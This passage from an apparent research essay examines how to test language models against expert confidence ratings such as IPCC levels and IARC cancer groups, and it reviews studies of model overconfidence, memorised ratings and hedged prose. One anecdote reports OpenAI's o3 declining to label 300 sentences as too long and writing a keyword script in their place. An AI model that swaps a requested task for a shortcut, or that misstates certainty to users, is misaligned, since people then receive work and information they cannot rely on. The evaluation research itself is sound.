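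Medical findings with GRADE ratings would make a useful second test set. The reviewers' reasons are usually on record, so a grader could check whether a model gave "moderate" because of imprecise results or just guessed. But GRADE wouldn't solve the main problems, because its levels have no probabilities attached and reviewers still have to judge how serious each weakness is. An evaluator should also score the two sets separately, because GRADE's levels don't match the IPCC's. Reviewers routinely give "low" to observational evidence, whereas IPCC authors are supposed to reserve "low confidence" for areas of major concern.

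### The case that the ratings are too cautious

Experts could rate claims consistently and still be too cautious. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) argue that the IPCC is too cautious. They counted 3,191 ratings in the physical-science report of the Fifth Assessment. In its summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms never exceeded 8% in the summaries or the main text of the chapters. They contrast this cautious tone with the overwhelming agreement among scientists that humans are changing the climate.

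They blame the guidance, the complexity of the subject and political pressure. They say political pressure leads to "seepage", in which scientists who expect attacks from opponents of climate policy choose weaker language to protect their credibility.

Their count doesn't show that the ratings are too low, however. A well-calibrated body would also give many medium ratings if it assessed difficult questions. In one of their own examples, the IPCC states as fact that human and natural influences on the planet's energy balance have had a combined warming effect, but it gives only low or medium confidence to the contributions of six of the ten influences it rates separately. The IPCC may have known less about the separate influences than about their total. The count also leaves out the findings the IPCC is most sure of, which it states as plain fact.

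They also cite more relevant studies, which projected larger changes than the IPCC did. One put warming by the end of the century about 15% higher than the Fifth Assessment did, and another put the lower ends of the likely ranges for sea-level rise more than 10 centimetres higher. But these are competing projections, so they show that some experts disagreed with the IPCC, not that it was wrong.

Experts' confidence ratings may also be too high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to earlier ones. They suggest that authors write down their own judgements before discussing them.

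The IPCC's best-known mistake was an overconfident claim in its Fourth Assessment that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, about three centuries earlier than the intended date. Under the expert standard, a model that called this implausible would have lost marks until the error came to light. According to *Uncertainty*, the same assessment was too cautious elsewhere, because it left out rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets. Because the ratings err in both directions, an evaluator can't fix the answer key by moving every rating up a level.

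### Comparing old statements with what happened

The obvious way to settle the argument is to check how past statements turned out. Most published checks concern global temperature, and their results vary.

Pielke (2013) compared observations up to 2012 with the predictions in the IPCC's first four reports and found that the world had warmed less than each of them predicted, even though he used the warmest of four temperature records. But according to Skeptical Science, Frame and Stone concluded that the IPCC had done quite well in its first report, from 1990, though perhaps partly "for the wrong reasons".

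*Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* later checked a prediction from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment in 2013. The IPCC had said, with medium confidence, that average temperatures in 2016–2035 would likely be 0.3 to 0.7°C above those of 1986–2005. Temperatures from 2016 to 2022 fell in the middle to warmer half of that range, and 2023 was heading for the upper end. The author judged the prediction reasonable but "perhaps a little cautious", and thought the lower limit could have been 0.4°C. The period doesn't end until 2035, so this verdict is provisional too.

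Climate projections are hard to grade partly because they depend on assumptions about emissions as well as on climate science. Calibration Ledger summarises a 2020 study by Hausfather and colleagues, which found that most projections from climate models published between 1970 and 2007 were accurate once corrected for actual greenhouse gas emissions. An evaluator who skipped that correction would blame the climate models for errors in economic forecasting.

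These results are reassuring about the underlying science, but they provide little evidence about whether findings rated "very likely" turn out to be true as often as the rating implies. Testing that would take many findings with the same rating, on different subjects, each with a known outcome. Global temperature is only one subject, and predictions from successive reports cover overlapping years.

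Even a small number of suitable claims would be informative. Suppose the IPCC had published ten independent "likely" ranges, each with exactly a 66% chance of containing the outcome. The chance that all ten would contain it is only 1.6% (0.66¹⁰). A perfect record would therefore suggest that the IPCC had been too cautious and could have narrowed the ranges or used a stronger term. It would still have followed its own rules, because "likely" covers 66% to 100%.

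Time is another obstacle. The University of Colorado's *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007* points out that the IPCC replaces its predictions every five to seven years, which is too short a period to test them. It also notes that the 1995, 2001 and 2007 revisions better matched temperatures already observed, which is much easier than predicting new ones.

Confidence levels can't be checked against frequencies, but an evaluator could test whether they are in the right order. If the scale works, later assessments should overturn "high confidence" findings less often than "medium confidence" ones. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, which sets comparable statements from the Fifth and Sixth Assessments side by side, would be a good starting point. Survival wouldn't prove a finding right, since later authors may have stayed close to the earlier report.

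### How the Atlantic rating has changed

Expert ratings of claims about the Atlantic overturning circulation show how quickly an answer key can go out of date. The IPCC has rated one claim about the circulation's past and another about its future. Keating's *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?* traces the history of the claim about the past.

| IPCC report | Has the circulation weakened over the long term? | Will it collapse abruptly this century? |
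|---|---|---|
| Fifth Assessment, 2013 | No observational evidence of a decline | Very unlikely (high confidence) |
| Special report on the ocean and ice, 2019 | Yes, since 1850–1900 (medium confidence) | Very unlikely (medium confidence) |
| Sixth Assessment, 2021 | Yes, during the 20th century (low confidence) | No (medium confidence) |

In 2013, the IPCC saw no evidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) had weakened. It had medium confidence in a weakening in 2019, but low confidence in 2021. Its forecasts changed too. It rated a collapse this century "very unlikely" with high confidence in 2013 and medium confidence in 2019, then dropped the likelihood term in 2021. A test based on the 2013 report would accept "less than a 10% chance" as the right answer, but the 2021 report doesn't support any number.

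Even climate scientists can confuse the 2019 and 2021 ratings. Midgley, Monteiro and Thornton, of Stellenbosch University, write that the Sixth Assessment had medium confidence that an abrupt collapse before 2100 is "very unlikely", which is the 2019 wording. They give the 2021 rating correctly elsewhere in the same article.

Research since 2021 has been mixed. Keating describes two studies from 2025 that support the IPCC. One examined 34 climate models and found a collapse this century unlikely. The other projected that the circulation would weaken by only 18–43% by 2100, even with very high emissions.

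Other studies are more worrying, though mostly for later centuries. When researchers ran some of the IPCC's climate models past 2100, the circulation eventually shut down in 25% of the runs with low emissions, 30% with medium emissions and 67% with very high emissions. They argued that the IPCC should revise its assessment of the risk. Another study found that a collapse could begin as early as 2063 with medium emissions.

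A collapse that begins this century need not contradict the IPCC, which calls a change "abrupt" if it takes three decades or less. Recent modelling suggests a full collapse could take a century or more, so the circulation could pass a point of no return before 2100 without collapsing abruptly by then.

In April 2026, Portmann and colleagues published a study that gave more weight to the climate models that best match ocean observations. This changed the expected weakening by 2100 under medium emissions from 32% (±37 points) to 51% (±8 points), according to climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026). Even the upper end, 59%, is below the 80% decline that researchers often count as a collapse.

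Some news coverage confused the 51% weakening with the chance of a collapse. For example, the British broadcaster Channel 4 News reported an over 50% chance of a "catastrophic slowdown" by the end of the century. The mistake was easy to make because the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf had given a similar number for the chance of a collapse. *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse* quotes him as saying that scientists once put the chance of a shutdown at "maybe 5%" and that it now looks like "more than 50%". That was his own judgement, based on several studies, not Portmann's result.

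*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June workshop where 61 specialists from 11 countries broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms. They disagreed most about whether it has weakened since about 1850, and also about whether realistic warming could tip it into collapse. They thought that about 20 years of direct measurements were not enough to separate the effect of human activity from natural variation.

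None of this clearly overturns the 2021 rating for the claim as the IPCC worded it. The strongest new evidence for concern is about the period after 2100, and studies of the period before then disagree. Medium confidence still looks defensible, but a model could reasonably argue for low or high confidence.

### What an imperfect key can still do

An evaluator might reply that the key doesn't have to be perfect, because random errors affect all models alike. This is largely right. Suppose each finding has an ideal rating, and the published one matches it 70% of the time. Otherwise it is one level too high or too low, with equal probability. Model A gives the ideal rating for 80% of findings and model B for 60%, and their errors are also one level up or down with equal probability. If the models' errors have nothing to do with the key's, the scores are

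- model A: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 59%,
- model B: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 48%.

The better model still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 11, and the evaluator needs roughly four times as many findings to detect that lead as reliably. A perfect model would score only 70%. The evaluator can therefore use the key to rank models, but the scores don't show how close any of them is to perfect.

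The calculation assumes that the models' errors are unrelated to the errors in the ratings, and often they won't be. Language models learn from IPCC reports and from articles about them, so they probably pick up some of the IPCC's mistakes. A model that has memorised a faulty rating will then score higher on that item than one that judged the evidence correctly. Outdated ratings are worse, because better-informed models will disagree with them more often. A noisy key is good enough for comparing models on settled findings, but not for deciding whether a model was right to disagree with a contested one.

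The simple remedy of accepting any answer within one level of the published rating is too generous. In the 300-sentence CLIMATEX test described earlier, a model that always answered "high" would score 83%, because only the 50 "low" findings are more than one level from "high".

It would be better to let the tolerance depend on how much experts disagree about each finding. An evaluator could ask ten experts for independent ratings and use the whole distribution as the key. The ranked probability score allows this if each 0 or 1 in the formula is replaced by the share of experts who chose that level or a lower one. Suppose two experts say "low", five "medium" and three "high":

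| Model's answer | Score if the key is "medium" | Score against the ten experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0 | 0.03 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Very high | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 20% low, 50% medium, 30% high | 0.03 | 0 |

Lower scores are better. The penalty for "high" falls by about half because three of the experts would agree with it, while "very high" is still a serious error. A model gets the best score by reporting how the experts are divided.

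Fresh panels would also help with outdated ratings. The June workshop shows that specialists will meet to discuss a single question, although its report lists points of agreement and disagreement rather than assigning IPCC ratings. A panel for an evaluation would have to rate the exact wording of each claim, preferably before any discussion, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise. It would be smaller than an IPCC author team and would skip the IPCC's long review, so the choice of members would matter more.

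Midgley and colleagues suggest a process by which the IPCC could add important new results to the existing evidence and provisionally update a rating between full assessments. If the IPCC adopted this, evaluators would have a more current answer key without having to convene their own experts.

### Marking a model that has newer evidence

The easiest remedy is to put a date in the question. "How confident was the IPCC in 2021 that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100?" has a fixed answer, so a model that replies "high confidence" is wrong even if later research supports that rating. The 2021 rating is only part of the evidence for answering "How confident should we be today?"

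Many users will ask the second question, and a good model may disagree with the rating. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, for example, is to follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree. Penalizing every disagreement would teach models to ignore new research, but excusing them all would let models justify any answer by mentioning a recent paper.

A grader can tell the two apart by examining the model's reasons. The model should first state the published rating correctly. The evidence it cites should exist, be too recent for the assessment to have included, and concern the same claim. The model should also mention important studies that point the other way, and how far it departs from the rating should match the strength of the evidence.

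Consider three answers about the Atlantic circulation that depart from the IPCC's medium confidence:

- One says that a 2026 study found a more than 50% chance of collapse by 2100. It has confused the amount of weakening with the probability of a collapse, so it should lose marks.
- Another has high confidence that there will be no abrupt collapse this century, and cites only the two reassuring studies from 2025. Its evidence is real and relevant, but it has left out the studies that disagree, so it deserves partial credit.
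- The last has slightly less confidence than the IPCC. It explains that recent studies disagree about how fast the circulation will weaken, and that the risk of a shutdown looks greater after 2100. This is a justified departure even if a later panel settles on medium confidence.

When a model's disagreement with the key is justified, the evaluator should remove the penalty but not give a bonus, because a bonus would encourage models to look for reasons to disagree. The evaluator should also publish how many penalties it removed, because a large number would suggest that the key needs replacing.

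Checking reasons takes more work than comparing two ratings. A fluent model may also be able to make a weak case sound strong, so the grader has to read the cited studies instead of judging how persuasive the answer is. That is practical for a few dozen contested findings, but dated questions and well-established ratings are better for the rest of a large test.

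## How models have done when tested against expert ratings

Only a few studies have tested language models against expert ratings. Most hid the rating of a published finding and asked the model to supply it. A model can answer correctly by judging the evidence, remembering the rating or picking up clues in the wording. A model that answers correctly might still leave the rating out when a user asks an ordinary question.

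### The first test on IPCC sentences

CLIMATEX, the set of 8,094 rated IPCC sentences, dates from 2023. Lacombe and colleagues removed the confidence level from the end of 300 of them and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Cohere's Command-XL to restore it. All three models are very old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 named the right level for 44.3% of the sentences, and 47.0% when it first saw four worked examples. Three college-educated volunteers who weren't scientists got 36.2%, hardly better than the 33.3% they would have got by answering "high" every time.

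The researchers concluded that the models consistently overstated the certainty of "low" and "medium" findings. Their tables support this, but GPT-4 also understated the certainty of "very high" findings by about as much. The table below gives average answers on a scale from 0 ("low") to 3 ("very high"). The last column is for a hypothetical rater who knows the right level for 32% of the sentences and picks one of the four levels at random for the rest.

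| Experts' rating | GPT-4, with examples | Volunteers | Imaginary rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.06 | 1.46 | 1.02 |
| Medium (1) | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| High (2) | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.66 |
| Very high (3) | 1.98 | 1.88 | 1.98 |

The imaginary rater doesn't tend to overstate anything, yet its averages and its 49% accuracy are much like GPT-4's. The pattern arises because the test offers no level below "low" or above "very high", so every mistake about a "low" finding is an overstatement and every mistake about a "very high" finding is an understatement. Any rater who is often unsure will make both errors, as the volunteers did.

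GPT-4's answers clustered near the middle of the scale, though, rather than being random. Its published precision and recall imply that it answered "medium" or "high" for 270 of the 300 sentences and "low" for only 6, although the experts had rated 50 of them "low". Staying near the middle is sensible under uncertainty because it limits how far off any answer can be. The pattern was similar outside climate science, where its ratings averaged 1.9, just below "high", for factual statements already confirmed as true.

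Average bias over the whole test is a better sign of overconfidence, because the test has as many "low" findings as "very high" ones. Command-XL overstated confidence by about 0.7 of a level, while GPT-4 (+0.08) and GPT-3.5 (−0.05) had average biases close to zero. Lacombe and colleagues found stronger evidence of overconfidence when they tested newer models in 2025. Of the 17 models and set-ups they list, 12 overstated confidence by 0.17 to 0.44 of a level.

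Even this could partly reflect the choice of sentences. IPCC summaries contain almost no "low" ratings, so a model that has learned this will tend to answer "high" when it doesn't recognise a sentence. That is a reasonable guess about an IPCC report, but it produces a positive bias on a test with so many "low" findings.

### How far wording alone can get

The 2025 study also gives several points of comparison for the models' accuracy.

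| Method | Accuracy on the 300 sentences |
|---|---|
| Always answering "high" | 33.3% |
| Three volunteers | 36.2% |
| A script that looks for keywords | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| A small classifier trained on CLIMATEX | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

The researchers got the script by accident when they asked OpenAI's o3 to label all 300 sentences at once. The model replied that the task was too long and wrote a short program instead. The program labeled a sentence "high" if it contained "very likely", "medium" if it contained "suggest" and "low" if it contained "unlikely", with other rules of the same kind. It had no knowledge of the climate, but it did better than the volunteers.

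The IPCC's rules help explain why this works. Authors are supposed to give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, so "very likely" in a sentence suggests that the missing rating is one of those two. But treating "unlikely" as a sign of low confidence confuses the probability of an event with the strength of the evidence.

The trained classifier did better still. It has 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and it was given only the sentences, not the evidence behind them. It had learned from the other 7,794 sentences in CLIMATEX which topics and phrases tend to go with which ratings. IPCC reports often state a finding in a chapter and again in a summary, so its training data may also have included near-copies of some test sentences. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is only 15 sentences and could easily be due to chance. But the classifier scored 53.7%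 without access to the evidence, so Gemini's 48.7% is only weak evidence that it was judging the science.

### Recall and search

Models may have been remembering ratings in the 2023 tests. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, shortly after the IPCC published its physical-science report and before it published the reports on impacts and mitigation. With worked examples, the slope relating GPT-3.5's answers to the experts' ratings was 0.44 for the physical-science report and 0.19 for the other two. Lacombe and colleagues thought this difference strongly suggested recall.

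They also acknowledged that the gap could arise because the reports cover different subjects. Ratings of policy findings may be less consistent than ratings of physical ones and therefore harder to predict, even for a model that has read neither report. The comparison is also small, with only 95 physical-science sentences, 10 of them rated "very high". The volunteers' results could help separate the two explanations, since the volunteers had presumably not memorised any of the reports. If they did better on the physical science too, the subject would be the likelier cause. Testing models trained after 2022 could also help, because the gap should shrink for them if recall explains it.

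With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to a perfect score, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models understand scientific claims well once they have the right evidence.

A simpler explanation is that the models found the answers. The IPCC's reports are online, with the rating in brackets after each sentence, and the 2023 instructions told models which reports the sentences came from. The CLIMATEX dataset, which includes the ratings, is also public. The researchers mention no step to block either source, so a search for a test sentence could have returned its rating. The high score therefore shows that a model with search can usually report a published rating, but not how well it would rate a body of evidence itself.

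The researchers could learn more by blocking IPCC pages and copies of the dataset, rerunning the test, and logging every page the model opens. Blocking those sources wouldn't be enough on its own, because other pages repeat the ratings. For example, the Met Office's article on the Atlantic circulation includes the words "medium confidence".

### Longer reasoning and newer models

The 2025 study also varied how much Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before answering. Accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning and peaked at 45.0% with a budget between 64 and 192 tokens. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model's average rating rose from 6% above the experts' average with no reasoning to 21% above it at 384 tokens.

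The rise in confidence can't come from the ends of the scale, because errors there would roughly cancel in an average over the whole test. The model did give higher ratings after reasoning for longer, but the effect on accuracy is less clear. The early gain is 10 sentences, which could be chance, and the recovery at large budgets doesn't fit the researchers' claim that more reasoning consistently makes things worse. They also varied the budget for only one model, which is now well over a year old.

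No study appears to have tested the leading models of 2026 on CLIMATEX or any other set of IPCC ratings. In the closest study, Koneru and colleagues (2026) tested only small and mid-sized open models on US climate ratings. The 48.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do. A higher score today would also be hard to interpret, because newer models may have seen CLIMATEX during training.

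### A test on cancer hazards

To see whether the results held outside climate science, Lacombe and colleagues used ratings from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. The IARC has sorted 1,053 chemicals, occupations and other exposures into five groups since 1971. Exposures in Group 1 cause cancer in people, those in Group 2A probably do, and those in Group 2B possibly do. Exposures in Group 3 are rated "not classifiable", and those in Group 4 probably don't cause cancer.

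The groups describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking is far more dangerous. A model can report both ratings correctly but misinterpret them as meaning that processed meat is as dangerous as smoking. It can make the same mistake with an IPCC finding by treating "high confidence" in an effect as evidence that the effect is large.

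Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right IARC group 66.9% of the time without reasoning and 62.4% with a little reasoning. The IARC has put close to half of everything it has reviewed in Group 3, "not classifiable", so a model that always gave that answer would still get nearly 50%.

The researchers also report that the model's overconfidence rose from 16% to 36% as it reasoned for longer. This increase is hard to interpret because the groups don't form a single scale of confidence. Group 3 means the evidence doesn't allow a conclusion, while Group 4 means there is some confidence in the opposite conclusion. A model that moves an exposure from Group 4 to Group 3 is expressing less confidence, but the move counts as a rise in confidence on a scale that runs from 4 up to 1.

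Recall could also help a model even more on this test than on CLIMATEX, because each question is little more than the name of a substance, and the IARC's list is public and widely copied. A model could do well by remembering that benzene is in Group 1 without knowing any of the studies on it.

### Choosing a rating and writing an answer

A model that can pick the right rating from a list may still not convey it in prose. The clearest evidence of this gap comes from a study of current models on a different subject. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The right answer was no, because the questions came from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind excluded those papers from the models' searches.

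Each model first answered as it would for any researcher. It then had to answer just yes or no in a fresh session with the same retrieved papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no for 98% of the questions, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said plainly that the question was open. Most of its other ordinary answers acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having largely answered it. All six systems had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between these two rates.

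Some of this hedging might be fair, since related papers often exist. But the models were wrong in 34 of the 43 cases where they claimed that a cited paper nearly answered one of these questions. When asked to check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. Two other AI models sorted the ordinary answers into "open", "hedged" and "studied", so the exact percentages depend partly on how they graded.

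Zyskind also compared 22 models that all received the same papers. The more capable models judged more accurately but had larger gaps. If the same is true for IPCC findings, a model could score higher on CLIMATEX while its ordinary answers stayed just as misleading. This is a guess, because judging whether a question is new differs from judging how well the evidence supports a finding.

The gap was fairly easy to close. Zyskind built each answer from a template that gave the model's own yes-or-no judgement first and then explained what the closest paper had left undone. This raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open from 8% to 95%. Just telling the models to begin with their judgement did much less, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly settled. It raised the average across the six systems from 52% to 63% when all of them had the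 same papers. A model could similarly start with "medium confidence" and then write three paragraphs that sound certain.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found that models' internal representations contain information about how strong medical evidence is, but that the grades the models state don't reflect it. A low score on a rating test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information.

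### Uncertainty in written climate answers

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) had seven models of the time write a short paragraph in answer to each of 300 climate questions. The questions came from popular Google searches, a list of climate myths and Wikipedia articles. People with degrees in climate-related fields then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that "the answer appropriately conveys the uncertainty involved".

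Average scores for uncertainty ranged from 2.05 for ChatGPT to 2.55 for Falcon, an open model. Uncertainty was the weakest of the eight qualities that raters judged for six of the seven models. Accuracy scores were much higher, between 2.81 and 3.81. The most common complaint was that an answer didn't say how certain something was when it should have. Raters selected this complaint in 57% to 88% of their assessments, depending on the model.

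The scores depend heavily on the GPT-4 critique that each rater saw before scoring an answer. Raters who had never seen such critiques gave GPT-4's answers 3.38 for uncertainty, compared with 2.21 from those who had. In a separate check on 30 answers with known flaws, most raters spotted 77% of the flaws with the critiques and 60% without, so the critiques helped raters find real problems. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that the critiques may also have led raters to see problems that weren't there.

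These scores also don't show whether the models overstated anything. Under the raters' criteria, an answer that omits "very high confidence" has the same flaw as one that omits "low confidence". Some of the questions also have settled answers. For example, one question was whether the world is heading towards an ice age, and a model can reasonably say no without discussing uncertainty. The instructions allowed for such cases, but the raters had no IPCC rating to compare with each answer.

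*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a newer test by some of the same researchers, covers better models but provides less information about uncertainty. It uses real questions from users of a climate chatbot and marking guides checked by leading climate scientists. *CLINB* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often showed PhD-level knowledge. The guidelines require answers to convey the right degree of uncertainty, but the main results give scores only for knowledge, presentation, citations and images, so an answer could earn a high mark for knowledge even if it was worded too confidently. Scoring uncertainty separately, against the IPCC's rating where one exists, would make *CLINB* the kind of test that is missing.

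Automated graders may catch excess caution but miss exaggerated certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how models distort certainty when they rewrite text, tested an existing classifier on scientific findings that the researchers had altered. The classifier detected edits that made a finding sound less certain, but its ratings hardly changed when the researchers added words such as "strongly" and "definitely".

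### Summaries that claim too much

Models can also exaggerate by widening a claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on who or what a result applies to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a result into a recommendation. In one case, researchers had written that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients, and DeepSeek summarised it as "a safe and effective treatment option".

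ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts contained such broad claims more often than the originals did, by 45 to 60 percentage points depending on the prompt. For the Claude models, the difference was at most 20 points. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim.

The researchers also had human experts' summaries of 100 medical articles. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. An odds ratio can sound larger than the difference it describes. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, the same ratio would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the percentage.

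Overgeneralising a claim is a different error from misstating confidence in it. A summary can widen a claim and still hedge it, as in "the drug may be effective in children", and Peters and Chin-Yee would count it as overgeneralised. They also counted some harmless changes, such as changing "did not increase" to "does not increase", which will mean much the same to many readers.

An expert rating applies to a particular claim, so it may not fit a broader version. If a model shortens the half-degree finding to "hot extremes will become more frequent", for example, "very likely" no longer fits. A grader should therefore check that the model is making the same claim before comparing its confidence with the experts'.

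Models may also pick up too much certainty from what they read. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly each of about 14,000 articles in eight journals stated its main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract and the conclusions. The two exceptions covered the humanities and social sciences. Full articles are often behind paywalls, so a model may see only the abstract and miss the authors' caveats.

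The explanation is plausible, but Thelwall didn't test any answers a model had written for a user. The strength ratings also come from a single model, and no human checked them. A direct test would be to ask a model the same question twice, once with the abstract and once with the full article, and compare how sure the answers sound.

### Controls that would separate judgement from recall

The simplest way to rule out recall is to use ratings that no model could have had access to. Lacombe and colleagues suggest testing on unpublished research. An evaluator could also ask a panel of experts to rate new findings and keep the ratings private until the test is over. The IPCC's Seventh Assessment will eventually supply many new ratings, which evaluators could use to test models trained before its publication, with search turned off.

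A model can score well on new ratings by repeating old ones it has memorized. If the IPCC left 80% of its ratings unchanged between two assessments, a model that repeated the earlier ratings would score 80% on the later ones. Evaluators should report separately on findings whose ratings changed, such as those about the Atlantic circulation, because repeating the old rating gives the wrong answer for these.

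Another control is to ask the model to rate a finding twice, first with a summary of the studies behind it and then with a weaker summary in which, say, half of the studies disagree. The rating should fall if the model is judging the evidence rather than reciting the published rating. Experts would have to rate both versions, because the size of the drop matters as well as its direction.

Some existing tests give models the evidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested whether 24 models reached the same conclusions as medical reviews when given the relevant articles. The questions were balanced across levels of evidence certainty. One version of EDB-Bio, the set of biological hypotheses that Igoe and colleagues built, asks for a probability before showing any evidence and again after each new result, which separates a model's starting belief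 from its use of the evidence.

Memorization can affect a model's answers even when the evidence in the prompt has been altered. Zyskind took open research questions and replaced the most closely related paper in the prompt with one that shared only the topic. The share of hedged answers fell by 47 points when the model hadn't memorized the missing paper, but by only 14 when it had. Evaluators should therefore first ask for the rating without any evidence, and separately analyse the findings that the model has already memorized. In another part of the study, Zyskind replaced real names with invented ones that returned no search results. A climate version could describe a fictional ocean current, which would have no published rating for the model to memorize.

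Rewording the finding would show how much a model depends on verbal clues. The evaluator could remove phrases such as "very likely" and "suggest", have an expert confirm that the claim hasn't changed, and run the keyword script on the new version to make sure that its advantage has gone. Used together, the three changes should affect models differently depending on how they arrive at their answers:

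| How the model chooses a rating | Evidence in the prompt made weaker | Verbal clues removed | Rating not yet published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the published rating | Rating stays the same | Little change in accuracy | Accuracy falls |
| Relies on verbal clues | Rating stays the same | Accuracy falls | Little change in accuracy |
| Judges the evidence | Rating falls | Little change in accuracy | Little change in accuracy |

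Real models probably do some of each, so the results will rarely match one row exactly. The evidence and the finding also need separate wording, because if the weaker summary is full of words like "might", a model that relies on verbal clues will lower its rating too.

None of these controls tests what the model would tell a user. To test that, the evaluator needs to ask about each finding twice, in separate conversations, as Zyskind did. In one, the user asks whether the Atlantic circulation will collapse abruptly this century. In the other, the model has to choose a confidence level for the claim that it won't. If the model chooses "medium" but tells the user flatly that there will be no collapse, better knowledge of the IPCC's ratings won't fix the problem, and the developer should work on how the model writes answers.
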